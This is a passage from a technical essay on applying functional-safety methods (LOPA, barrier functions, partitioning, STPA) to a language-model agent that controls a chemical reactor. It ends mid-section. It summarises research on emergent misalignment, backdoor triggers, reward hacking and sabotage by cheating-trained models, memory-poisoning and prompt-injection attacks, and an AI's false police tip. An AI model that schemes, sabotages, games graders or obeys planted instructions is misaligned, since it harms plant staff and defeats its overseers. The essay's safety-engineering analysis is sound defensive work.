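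Suppose engineers build this device to SIL 1 for functions used often, so that it fails dangerously at most 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or 0.088 times a year. If someone repairs it as soon as one dangerous set-point gets through, the reactor receives at most 0.088 of them a year, however bad the model is. That is less than half the 0.2 a year that the LOPA assumed for the agent. The trip then needs a PFD of at most 0.11, which SIL 1 provides. For this hazard, the owner no longer needs 109,000 tests of the model, but does have to show that the device and the trip won't fail together.

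A fixed limit on the output doesn't cover every hazard. A reactor responds slowly, so the same command can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is already in the vessel. If the reactor heats up by 2 °C a minute and keeps doing so for five minutes after the heating stops, the envelope has to act at 75 °C to keep it below 85 °C. A set-point that is too low meets the 70 °C limit but lets unreacted feed build up.

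Control engineers handle this with barrier functions, one of the methods that TR 5469 recommends for such systems. They choose a quantity h, calculated from the state of the plant, that stays at or above zero as long as the plant is safe. For the reactor it could be

h = 85 − T − 0.08m

where T is the temperature in °C and m is the unreacted feed in kilograms. The assumed 0.08 is the number of degrees by which each kilogram would heat the contents if it reacted. At 60 °C with 200 kg of unreacted feed, h is 9. If the cooling failed at that moment and all the feed reacted at once, the reactor would reach 76 °C, which is 9 degrees below the limit.

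Adding feed lowers h and cooling raises it. The envelope lets the agent do anything that doesn't reduce h too quickly:

rate of change of h ≥ −0.1h per minute

At h = 9, the margin may shrink by at most 0.9 degrees a minute, which allows about 11 kg of feed a minute even with no cooling. At h = 1, the feed limit falls to 1.25 kg a minute, so the reactor can approach the boundary but not cross it. The agent can choose the temperature and timing within those limits, which apply whether or not its reasoning is good.

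This protection has drawbacks. No sensor measures unreacted feed directly, so software has to estimate it from the feed meter and the heat that the cooling water carries away, and those instruments become part of the safety function. Engineers also have to avoid making the envelope too tight. If it allowed only set-points within one degree of the recipe, the agent would in effect copy the recipe, and the owner would gain nothing useful from the language model.

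### When harm depends on meaning

An envelope, like any conventional checker, needs a limit that someone can write down, and that limit is much harder to write for a sentence than for a temperature. If the agent tells an operator that the cooling "looks normal", no fixed limit can show whether that is true or what the operator will do after reading it. For example, the false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police was an ordinary form filled in with ordinary words.

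Designers can sometimes turn part of the meaning of an agent's output into a measurement. The maintenance system could accept an order to take a pump out of service only if that pump's vibration readings were above a limit. Software could insert temperatures and flows into the agent's answers directly from the plant database so that the agent couldn't misquote them. It could also block any message that contained the quantities in a secret recipe, although the agent could still reveal the recipe in a paraphrase.

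| Function | What an envelope can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes temperature set-points | The value, the rate of change and the unreacted feed | Whether a permitted change is good for the product |
| Suspends alarms | Which alarm, for how long and in which phase of the batch | Whether the alarm is really false |
| Files maintenance orders | Whether the equipment is in use and its readings suggest wear | Whether the agent has described the fault correctly |
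| Answers questions from plant data | Whether the figures match the database | Whether the answer misleads the reader |

The gap in the last column for answers is the hazard itself, so the owner has to put the protection somewhere else. The gaps for set-points mostly cost money.

The owner can do this in the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) divides a safety case into claims, the argument that supports them, and the evidence behind the argument. In one of the paper's examples, a component reports whether a worker is in a given area, and the supplier claims that the report is always correct under certain assumptions. Nobody could support such a claim for everything a language model might be asked about a reactor, but the owner could claim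 that no operator needs the agent's answer to keep the reactor safe. The evidence would be a separate display of temperature and cooling flow, alarms that don't pass through the agent, and drills in which operators handled a cooling failure with the agent switched off.

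## Separating functions that share one model

The plant agent's four functions need different integrity levels, but a single language model performs all of them. Under IEC 61508, a system that mixes levels must meet the highest one throughout, unless engineers can show that its functions are sufficiently independent. Engineers have known how to show this independence in ordinary software for decades.

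### How ordinary programs share a computer

Older airliners had a separate computer for nearly every function. When manufacturers began putting several functions on one computer to save weight, a fault in a minor program could in principle corrupt a critical one. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) set the standard that a fault in one function should affect the others no more than it would if each function ran on its own computer and only dedicated wires connected them.

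Suppose the plant ran the trip's program on the same computer as a program that prints shift reports. Memory protection would give each program its own area of memory. A circuit in the processor checks every read and write against a table, so if the report program tries to overwrite the trip's 85 °C limit, the processor blocks it. Fixed scheduling gives each program its own time slots. In every 100 milliseconds, the trip's program might get the first 40 and the report program the next 20. If the report program gets stuck in a loop, a timer interrupts it and the trip still runs on schedule.

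The operating system sets up the table and the timer, so a fault in it could defeat both protections. It therefore has to meet the trip's safety integrity level. This is feasible because the critical part can be small. The core of the seL4 operating system had about 8,700 lines of C in 2009, when its developers published a mathematical proof that the code matched its specification.

If there is good evidence of this kind, the report program needs only ordinary quality management. Otherwise, it has to meet the same safety integrity level as the trip.

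### Why weights have no such boundary

A language model uses largely the same weights for every request, and none are assigned specifically to set-points or alarms. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each word activates only some of the weights. This doesn't separate the plant's functions, because training determines which expert handles which word without tying any expert to a function, and every word also passes through layers that all the experts share.

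A very simple model shows why training for one function affects the others. Let the output be w·x, which multiplies each feature of the input x by its weight and adds up the results. To correct an error e on an input a, training adds ηe × a to the weights, where η is the size of the training step. The output for a different input b then changes by

ηe × (a·b)

Suppose the features are "mentions reactor 1", "asks for a temperature" and "concerns an alarm". A set-point request is then (1, 1, 0) and an alarm request is (1, 0, 1). The correction changes the output for the set-point request by 2ηe and the output for the alarm request by ηe, although the training example did not concern an alarm. The side effect is zero only when the two requests have no features in common. Real networks are far more complicated, but two requests about the same reactor are likely to share features in them too.

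Clause 9.2.2 of TR 5469 calls this problem non-separability. In ordinary development, each risk has one or more mitigations, and designers usually keep these from interfering with each other so that engineers can check each one separately. With a learned model, a developer can add training data to reduce one risk but can't be certain how the data will affect the model or test that effect on its own. Any data the developer adds later to reduce another risk also affect the existing mitigations.

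Adding 500 examples that teach the plant's agent not to suspend real alarms might also make it slower to lower a temperature when a batch needs it. To find out, the owner would have to repeat the roughly 109,000 set-point tests.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The guidance has no measurements of how large such side effects can be. Betley and colleagues (2025) measured one in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small, specialised set of 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without disclosing them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

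When the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security course, most of this effect disappeared. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something more general from the first set of examples, perhaps that it was an assistant that harms its users. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

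*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looked for the mechanism in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while answering. Harmful training data from four unrelated fields all acted through the same small set of patterns, which were present before any fine-tuning. Suppressing these patterns during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced rates of up to 45.4%. A third experiment removed the same patterns from the updates to the weights. It is the closest of the three to memory protection, because it restricts what training may change, but it barely lowered the rate, to 26.6%.

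An owner could cause a milder version of this by accident. Suppose the plant fine-tunes its agent on ten years of alarm logs, and the operators in those logs often suspended alarms without checking. The agent might learn which alarms are a nuisance, or it might learn that people at this plant don't check things. The second lesson would also affect its set-points.

Training data from fields other than programming can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest. One version of this repair raised the honesty score to 74.6%, but 20.8% of answers were still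 misaligned. A developer who retested only honesty after this repair would have thought the model was better than before the fine-tuning.

There is some dispute about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when they controlled for answer length. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but varies from question to question, and that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning can partly predict which questions it will affect.

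These results are a good reason not to assume that every fine-tuned model turns malicious, but they don't support a claim that two functions are separate. If a detail as minor as the length of the training answers changes how far the damage spreads, an engineer is unlikely to be able to bound the spread in advance.

An overall score is not enough to detect the damage either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and 13 training sets on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and showed that two models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways. An owner with access to the weights can at least look for signs of narrow training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) could tell what a model had been fine-tuned on by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning.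 But an owner who learned that a supplier had trained the model on alarm logs still wouldn't know how that training had affected its handling of set-points.

### Habits that spread through reinforcement learning

Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any habit that accompanies high scores also becomes more common, even if the grader does not check for it.

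Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

covariance of score and trait ÷ average score

Suppose a supplier trains a model to write shift reports, and 20% of the reports claim that the agent filed a maintenance order when it never checked. The grader gives confident reports higher scores, so these average 0.8 and the rest average 0.6. The overall average is 0.64, and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.032. In one round, the share of reports with unchecked claims rises by 0.032 ÷ 0.64 = 0.05, from 20% to 25%. If the scores stay the same, the share reaches 82% after ten rounds. Real training takes much smaller steps, but when Soubki and colleagues applied their version of the equation to language models, its estimates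 closely followed the changes they measured.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related equation with one constant, which the developers fitted on a single training run. Its predictions of how much each part of the reward would rise had a correlation of 0.79 with the results of 318 runs. The developers used such predictions to suppress unwanted habits like unnecessary formatting, which was possible because they knew which habits to measure. A plant that buys a finished model usually doesn't know what the supplier rewarded, let alone which other habits the model learned as a result.

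General-purpose agents may be especially prone to habits that cross functions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that spreading the same amount of training over more varied tasks favors strategies that work on all of them. In 1,000 rounds of training on one task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded 1,000 times. If every round uses a new task, each such trick can be rewarded at most once, but a general strategy, such as working out what the grader will reward, can still be rewarded 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training lets reasoning about the grader become dominant even if it was very rare at first.

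If this is right, the varied training that makes an agent useful for many functions also favours traits that affect all of them. The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader would reward one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), a small replication, didn't find this effect in the open model Olmo 3.

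Experiments on cheating have produced similarly conflicting results. Hubinger and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, taught a model some ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it in environments where cheating earned rewards. The model then cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage, including of the code for the researchers' own paper. After ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two open models to cheat without first teaching them how. The cheating spread to environments with a different structure, but the models did not become malicious.

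Both studies count against separating functions that share one model. In the second, the cheating spread beyond what the model was trained to do. In the first, the safety training didn't carry over widely enough, so the plant's owner couldn't assume that an agent taught in chat to check temperatures would also check them when writing set-points overnight.

A function's own test score may not show that anything has changed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four controlled environments where models could learn shortcuts, such as overstating their confidence in their answers. In some cases, the normal performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

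### Removing a capability

Developers have also tried to remove one capability from a model without affecting the others. If that worked cleanly, it would suggest that capabilities are stored in separate parts of the weights.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during training, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. The company traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

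To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot gave the model the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and the compiled program to attack. The model succeeded if it made the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of these tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore prevented about a sixth of the rise, or 9.5 of 57 points.

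In fairness to Moonshot, the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so the cuts probably couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. But the most likely explanation for the small effect is that hacking consists largely of ordinary programming skills. Someone who can read code closely, guess where it will break and write a program to test the guess can find a security flaw, even if they have never studied one.

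Filtering works better when the unwanted capability depends on specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models lacked the knowledge, and further training on about 300 million tokens of such text, over 10,000 steps, did not fully restore it. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

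Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, is less reliable. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the rest, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

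The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a partition inside the weights. The researchers set aside some of a small model's weights for biology. During training on Wikipedia, text labelled as biology could change only those weights, which the researchers deleted afterwards. When the labels were imperfect, this removed biology with less harm to the rest of the model than filtering the data did. Restoring the knowledge also took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

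This is a real advance, but the reserved weights are less isolated than a protected area of memory. They work on numbers that the shared weights produce, so a later change to the shared weights would still alter the model's answers about biology. The method is also designed to delete a capability, whereas the plant's owner wants to keep all four functions. Choosing a set-point and judging an alarm both require knowing how the reactor behaves, so these functions overlap, as hacking and programming do, more than biological weapons overlap with other subjects.

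Some researchers think neural networks are more orderly inside than most people assume. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who examined the neurons of the model Qwen3-32B and judged that about 90% had one main role. If that holds up, it could make models much easier to understand, but it wouldn't by itself separate the plant's four functions, because all four would still use a neuron that only recognises temperatures.

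### Separate permissions

Since the weights offer no dependable boundary, the owner has to put one somewhere else. The easiest place is around the tools.

At the plant, each function could run as a separate process with its own account. The account for answering questions can read plant data but can't write anything, and the account for set-points can't access the alarm system. Conventional software checks every command against the account's permissions, just as a processor checks every write to memory. The control system will therefore reject every request for 95 °C from the function that answers questions, even if the model is confused or malicious.

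This works only if the accounts are really separate. If one process holds all four passwords and the model picks which to use, the partition depends on the model's choice. The owner also has to watch for one function acting through another. If the set-point function accepts messages from the question-answering function, a bad request can reach the reactor through an account that is authorized to make it.

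For answers, the owner could go further and use a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Typically, an optical transmitter sits on the plant's side and a receiver on the other, with no path back. The agent could then read every temperature in the plant but would be physically unable to change any of them, though its answers could still be wrong.

Permissions keep each function's access separate, but the functions still share one model, with the same tendencies and errors, so permissions don't improve the set-points.

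### Separate instances and memories

An instance is one running copy of a model with its own conversation. If one instance answers questions and another changes set-points, neither has access to the other's conversation, so a misleading message in one doesn't affect the other.

Many agents also keep notes between conversations, and shared notes can undo the separation. Suppose an operator tells the question-answering instance that the sensor on reactor 1 reads ten degrees high, and the instance saves this as a fact. A technician replaces the sensor the next day. A week later the set-point instance reads the note, subtracts ten degrees from a correct reading, and raises the temperature. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that use the same route, in which text from an outside source stays in an agent's memory and later leads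 to an unauthorised action. Among 22 studies the paper examined that had tested attacks on agents and released materials such as code, attacks through memory were among the most common, while threats that persist or develop over a long period got less coverage.

Giving each function its own memory closes this route but is less convenient, because operators have to tell the agent some things twice. The instances still have the same weights, so if the model has learned the wrong temperature for a solvent, every instance will have the same error.

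### Separate weights

The owner could also give each function its own model. Training the question-answering model on shift reports then can't change the set-point model, so the owner doesn't have to repeat the set-point tests. Another option, which takes less memory, is to use adapters, small sets of extra weights that software adds to a shared model when it loads. An adapter trained for alarms has no effect on set-points as long as nobody alters the shared model and the software loads the right adapter each time.

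Of these arrangements, only this one deals directly with clause 9.2.2, because it stops training for one function from disturbing another. However, functions with adapters still inherit every flaw of the shared model, and even models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes.

Many owners won't have the choice because they rent access to a supplier's model. When the supplier updates it, all four functions change on the same day.

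### Different safeguards on one model

In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic changed who may use which abilities, unlike Moonshot, which changed what its model learned.

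The plant could copy this arrangement by putting one model behind two gateways. The gateway for questions would let nearly everything through, and the gateway for set-points would check each request and each answer. This would shield people from some of what the model can do. Both gateways would still use the same weights, so a habit such as overclaiming will come through both unless a safeguard checks for it.

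The owner can claim an integrity level for such a safeguard only if it is conventional, like the 70 °C limit. If the safeguard is a second language model, somebody has to measure how much it misses.

The safeguard also has to stay between the model and its users. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that developers are less able to restrict or monitor a model once people have downloaded it. Someone who runs Kimi on their own computer can leave out any outside safeguard, which helps explain why Moonshot worked on the training data instead.

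### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The CaMeL design protects against prompt injection by separating the text an agent reads from the decisions about what it does. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025).

Suppose an operator asks the agent to file a maintenance order for whichever pump the night log describes as noisy. CaMeL handles the request in stages:

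1. A planning model sees the operator's request but not the log. It writes a short program: read the log, find the noisy pump, file an order for that pump.
2. Conventional software, called an interpreter, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs something from the log, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as "pump 3".
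4. The interpreter records that "pump 3" came from the log. Before it files the order, it checks a written policy on what values from the log may be used for.

If an attacker writes "and raise reactor 1 to 95 °C" in the log, the planning model never reads it, so the program has no such step. The attacker could still get the second model to return "pump 7". But the system records where that value came from, so the policy can require a person to confirm before any value from the log takes equipment out of service.

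The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It also used nearly three times as much text in a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. The design doesn't suit some tasks. For example, if an operator says "do whatever the handover note asks", the planning model can't write the steps without reading the note.

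CaMeL's two models can be copies of the same one, so it doesn't separate anything in the weights. The planning model can still write a bad plan without an attacker, and the second model can misread the log. If an operator only wants a summary of the log, a sentence planted in it can make the summary false without breaking any policy.

The interpreter is the important part for a safety engineer. It is conventional software whose function can be specified, so a team could in principle develop it to an integrity level. Nobody has done so yet, and the existing version is a research prototype. The policies would need the same care, since a policy that lets values from the log into set-point commands would defeat the design.

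### Which partitions can carry an integrity claim

The partitions differ in what an owner could write in a safety case.

| Partition | What it isolates | What stays shared | What the owner can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, unlearning or reserved weights | Some knowledge or skill | All the remaining weights | That the model does worse on certain tests |
| Separate permissions | Each function's tools | The model, and any messages between functions | "This function can't write set-points", at the level of whatever enforces it |
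| Separate instances and memories | Conversations and notes | The weights | That text read by one function doesn't reach another |
| Separate models or adapters | The effects of later training | Flaws from the shared model or from similar training | That tests of one function stay valid when another is retrained |
| Different safeguards on one model | Who can get which outputs | The weights | Whatever the safeguard itself can demonstrate |
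| CaMeL | Actions from untrusted text | The weights, and mistakes in the plan | "Text in the log can't add an action", at the level of the interpreter and its policies |

A claim at a safety integrity level can rest only on conventional software or hardware outside the model, because engineers know how to show that those components work. The claim is always that a function cannot do something. Claiming that the model chooses good set-points still requires evidence about the model itself, because no partition in the table supports that claim.

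The software that enforces the separation must meet the safety integrity level of the claim it supports, just as the operating system under the trip's program must. An ordinary office server that checks passwords can't support a SIL 1 claim that the question-answering function never writes set-points. The data diode is a much better candidate because so little in it can go wrong.

A shared system must meet the highest level required for any of its functions. What this rule demands of an agent depends on the safeguards around the model. With the operator, the relief valve and the SIL 1 trip in place, the set-point function needs less than SIL 1. If the limits on alarms and maintenance orders bring those functions below SIL 1 too, then no function in the model needs SIL 1, and sharing the weights adds no requirement under the rule.

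If the owner removes the trip, the set-point function needs SIL 1, and so does everything else the model does, including writing shift reports. Nobody could show that all of these functions meet SIL 1. When a model is too hard to test, TR 5469 suggests a similar solution, which is to change the design so that the risk no longer depends on the model.

Even strict permissions can still allow harm from a combination of actions that are each permitted. For example, the account for maintenance orders could take a cooling pump out of service while the account for set-points raises a temperature. Checking each account separately would not reveal a problem.

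## Finding hazards that come from combinations of functions

Suppose the plant postponed Tuesday's cleaning of reactor 1, but nobody closed the maintenance order. On Tuesday night the agent reads the order and concludes that the reactor is empty and under maintenance, when it is actually halfway through a batch.

The agent then does three things that would make sense for an empty reactor. It suspends the high-temperature alarm, which would otherwise sound for no reason. It files an order to isolate the relief valve, because an empty vessel is a good opportunity to test the valve. It also sets the temperature to 95 °C to dry the vessel.

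### How one false belief changes the calculation

With no approver, the layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for bad set-points gave the trip a target PFD of 0.05, which is SIL 1. It assumed that the operator misses one alarm in ten and that the relief valve fails one time in 100. If the alarm is silent, the operator misses everything, and without a trip the vessel would burst

0.2 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year.

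The owner tolerates 0.00001, so the trip now needs a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2. If the relief valve is also out of service, every dangerous set-point reaches the trip.

| What the agent does besides writing a dangerous set-point | Operator misses | Relief valve fails | PFD the trip needs | Level of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.05 | SIL 1 |
| Suspends the alarm | Always | 1 in 100 | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
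| Has the relief valve isolated | 1 in 10 | Always | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
| Both | Always | Always | 0.00005 | SIL 4 |

Process engineers normally take a SIL 4 result as a reason to redesign the plant, not to look for a better trip.

The table's figures are too pessimistic because they are calculated as if the agent takes the extra actions every time it writes a dangerous set-point. But even if the full combination occurs with only one dangerous set-point in 250, the trip's target is 0.01, on the border of SIL 2. At 0.2 dangerous set-points a year, 250 of them would take 1,250 years, so nobody can show from the plant's records that the combination is rarer than that.

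Failure rates for the separate functions would be misleading here. Suppose the agent wrongly suspends the alarm on one occasion in 1,000 and wrongly has the valve isolated equally often. If these mistakes were independent, only one dangerous set-point in a million would coincide with both, and the owner could ignore the possibility. But all three actions depend on a single belief, so the mistakes tend to happen together.

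No analysis of a single function would reveal this. The set-point calculation assumes that the alarm and relief valve work. The alarm analysis correctly finds that suspending an alarm on an empty vessel harms nobody. The maintenance-order analysis covers pumps and sensors.

Incorrect maintenance records could defeat the safeguards in the mixed allocation. The alarm system refuses to suspend the high-temperature alarm on a running reactor, but if it uses those records to check whether the reactor is running, it gets the same wrong answer as the agent. One person confirms before any equipment goes out of service and another approves each set-point, but both may check the same records and find an open cleaning order that seems to justify the requests. No computer can disable the relief valve, because it is mechanical, but a maintenance crew with a confirmed order can still disable it.

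### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that engineers can't get it just by assembling reliable parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts with the usual way of handling complexity, dividing a system into parts, studying each one and combining the results. This works well for some properties, such as the weight of an aircraft, which is the sum of the weights of its parts. But the method depends on four assumptions, and none of them holds for the plant agent.

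| Assumption | What happens at the plant |
|---|---|
| Each part operates independently | Three functions act on one belief |
| A part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole | A tester who tries out the alarm function alone would probably give it the correct state of the reactor |
| There are no feedback loops or indirect interactions | The agent files orders that change the maintenance records, then reads those records |
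| Analysts can examine interactions in pairs and combine the results | Some harms need three functions at once |

Leveson and Thomas support the argument with accidents in which every part worked as designed. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, and software that shut down the engines as soon as it received their signal. The legs shook when they unfolded, which produced a false signal, and the software probably shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had detected a real vibration and the software had followed its requirements, but nobody had accounted for the vibration in those requirements.

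More reliable software would have shut the engines down just as promptly. A reliable part does its specified job every time, which does not prevent an accident when that job is dangerous in the circumstances.

### The functional safety reply

Functional safety engineers can answer that they, too, usually start from the whole system. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, a survey of common designs and arguments in the field, note that a hazard analysis usually covers the whole system. Engineers first ask what could burst the vessel, then decide which functions should prevent it. Interactions between functions are therefore in scope from the start.

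Part of the disagreement is about what the word "failure" means. In functional safety, a wrong specification is a systematic failure, so the lander's software did fail. Gleirscher and Kugele make a similar point about a mobile robot that kills someone because its designers gave it no way to stop early enough for moving obstacles. No component broke, so the robot had a systematic fault only if a missing feature counts as one.

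LOPA also requires a protection layer to be independent of the initiating event before it counts. An analyst who applied this rule strictly would have caught the problem at the plant. They would have given no credit for an alarm that the agent can suspend, or for a relief valve that it can arrange to have taken out of service, and would have arrived at SIL 4 straight away.

The reply is right about the rules, but somebody still has to notice that they apply. An analyst working on set-points would have to know that the same agent also files maintenance orders, and that one of those orders could isolate the relief valve. Drawings of a conventional plant show how pipes and wires connect the equipment, but an agent can connect any two of its functions through something it has read. Gleirscher and Kugele also found a lack of research on breaking a system's safety into separate local concerns,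 as function-by-function allocation must do.

### STPA on the same reactor

STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) is a procedure based on Leveson's argument. It treats accidents as control problems, so analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even if nothing has broken. The analysis has four steps.

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The owner lists the losses that nobody will accept, such as a death, a wrecked reactor or a leaked recipe. The analysts then write down the states of the whole plant that could lead to those losses. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten of these hazards, and none of them should refer to an individual component. Two are enough for the burst vessel:

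- The reactor's contents get hotter than the vessel can withstand.
- A reaction runs with less protection than its risk calculation assumes.

The plant's earlier hazard table, which listed ways for each function to fail, did not include the second hazard. A hazard can be restated as a constraint that rules it out, in this case that no reaction may run with less protection than its risk calculation assumes.

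In **Step 2**, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Part of the plant's diagram would look like this in table form.

| Controller | Commands | How it learns whether the reactor is running |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Requests to the agent, approvals of set-points | Displays, the agent's answers and maintenance records |
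| Agent | Set-points, alarm suspensions, maintenance orders | Plant data and maintenance records |
| Alarm system | Sounds an alarm or stays silent | Maintenance records |
| Maintenance supervisor | Tells a crew to isolate equipment | Maintenance records |

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram sometimes makes a flaw obvious. Here the last column shows that every controller relies on the maintenance records, which the agent can write to.

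**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** Analysts consider four ways each command could lead to a hazard. In *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, Thomas analyzes a reactor in which a computer controls one valve for a toxic catalyst and another for cooling water. One unsafe control action in the example is closing the water valve while the catalyst valve is open. Closing the water valve is an ordinary command, and the danger comes from the position of the other valve.

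| How a command can cause a hazard | Example for the plant agent |
|---|---|
| The agent gives it | The agent suspends the high-temperature alarm while there is feed in the vessel |
| The agent doesn't give it | The agent doesn't restore the alarm when feed starts to flow |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent orders the isolation of the relief valve before the vessel is empty |
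| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A suspension continues into the next batch |

These closely resemble the aviation prompts (absent, wrong, late, unrequested). The main difference is that each entry must specify the situation that makes the command dangerous, which can include what the agent's other functions have done. The situation must be the plant's actual state, not what the agent believes it to be. Analysts also may not remove an entry on the grounds that a safeguard exists, whereas LOPA gives credit for safeguards.

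Leveson and Thomas say the four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but there is no similar proof that analysts have thought of every situation in which an action could be unsafe.

**Step 4: causes.** The analysts then ask why the agent would suspend the alarm with feed in the vessel. The likely answer is that it believes the vessel is empty. In STPA, a controller's beliefs about what it controls are called its process model. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to stop at "flawed process model", because those words don't tell anyone what to fix. At the plant, the belief could be wrong for several reasons:

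- Nobody closed the old cleaning order.
- An operator typed the wrong reactor number.
- The agent had filed an order for next week, and the system marked the reactor as out of service immediately.
- The agent doesn't look at the feed meter.

This step also covers safe commands that have no effect. If the agent discovers its mistake and tries to restore the alarm after the supervisor has gone home, the request may sit in a queue, because a rule meant to make the alarms safer requires the supervisor to approve changes to them.

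Each cause leads to a requirement that the owner can give to a designer:

- The alarm system works out whether the reactor is running from the feed meter and the temperature, not from the maintenance records.
- The agent can't order work on the relief valve, and a crew isolates the valve only after checking at the vessel that it is empty.
- The control system rejects a higher set-point while the alarm is suspended or the relief valve is out of service.
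- Restoring an alarm never needs approval.

If the owner can show that these measures work, the owner can count the operator and the relief valve in the LOPA again, and the trip's target goes back to 0.05. The owner needs STPA to find the combination and LOPA to estimate how much it matters, because STPA produces no probabilities.

Some evidence suggests that STPA finds things other methods overlook. Thomas cites a medical blood gas analyser for which an existing analysis had found 75 causes of accidents. A student using STPA found 175 with less effort, including nine scenarios that led to a serious recall. In a blind study by the Electric Power Research Institute, only STPA found the scenario behind a real accident. Thomas teaches the method and helped develop it, and a longer list of causes doesn't by itself make anything safer. The blind study is more convincing because the analysts didn't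 know what they were supposed to find.

STPA is harder to apply to a language model than to the lander. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) represents the lander's mistake as a false belief that the spacecraft is on the ground. An engineer could find that belief in the program as a stored value. A language model has no such value for "reactor 1 is empty". The belief might appear in its written reasoning, or affect its actions without appearing anywhere people can read.

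### How many combinations there are

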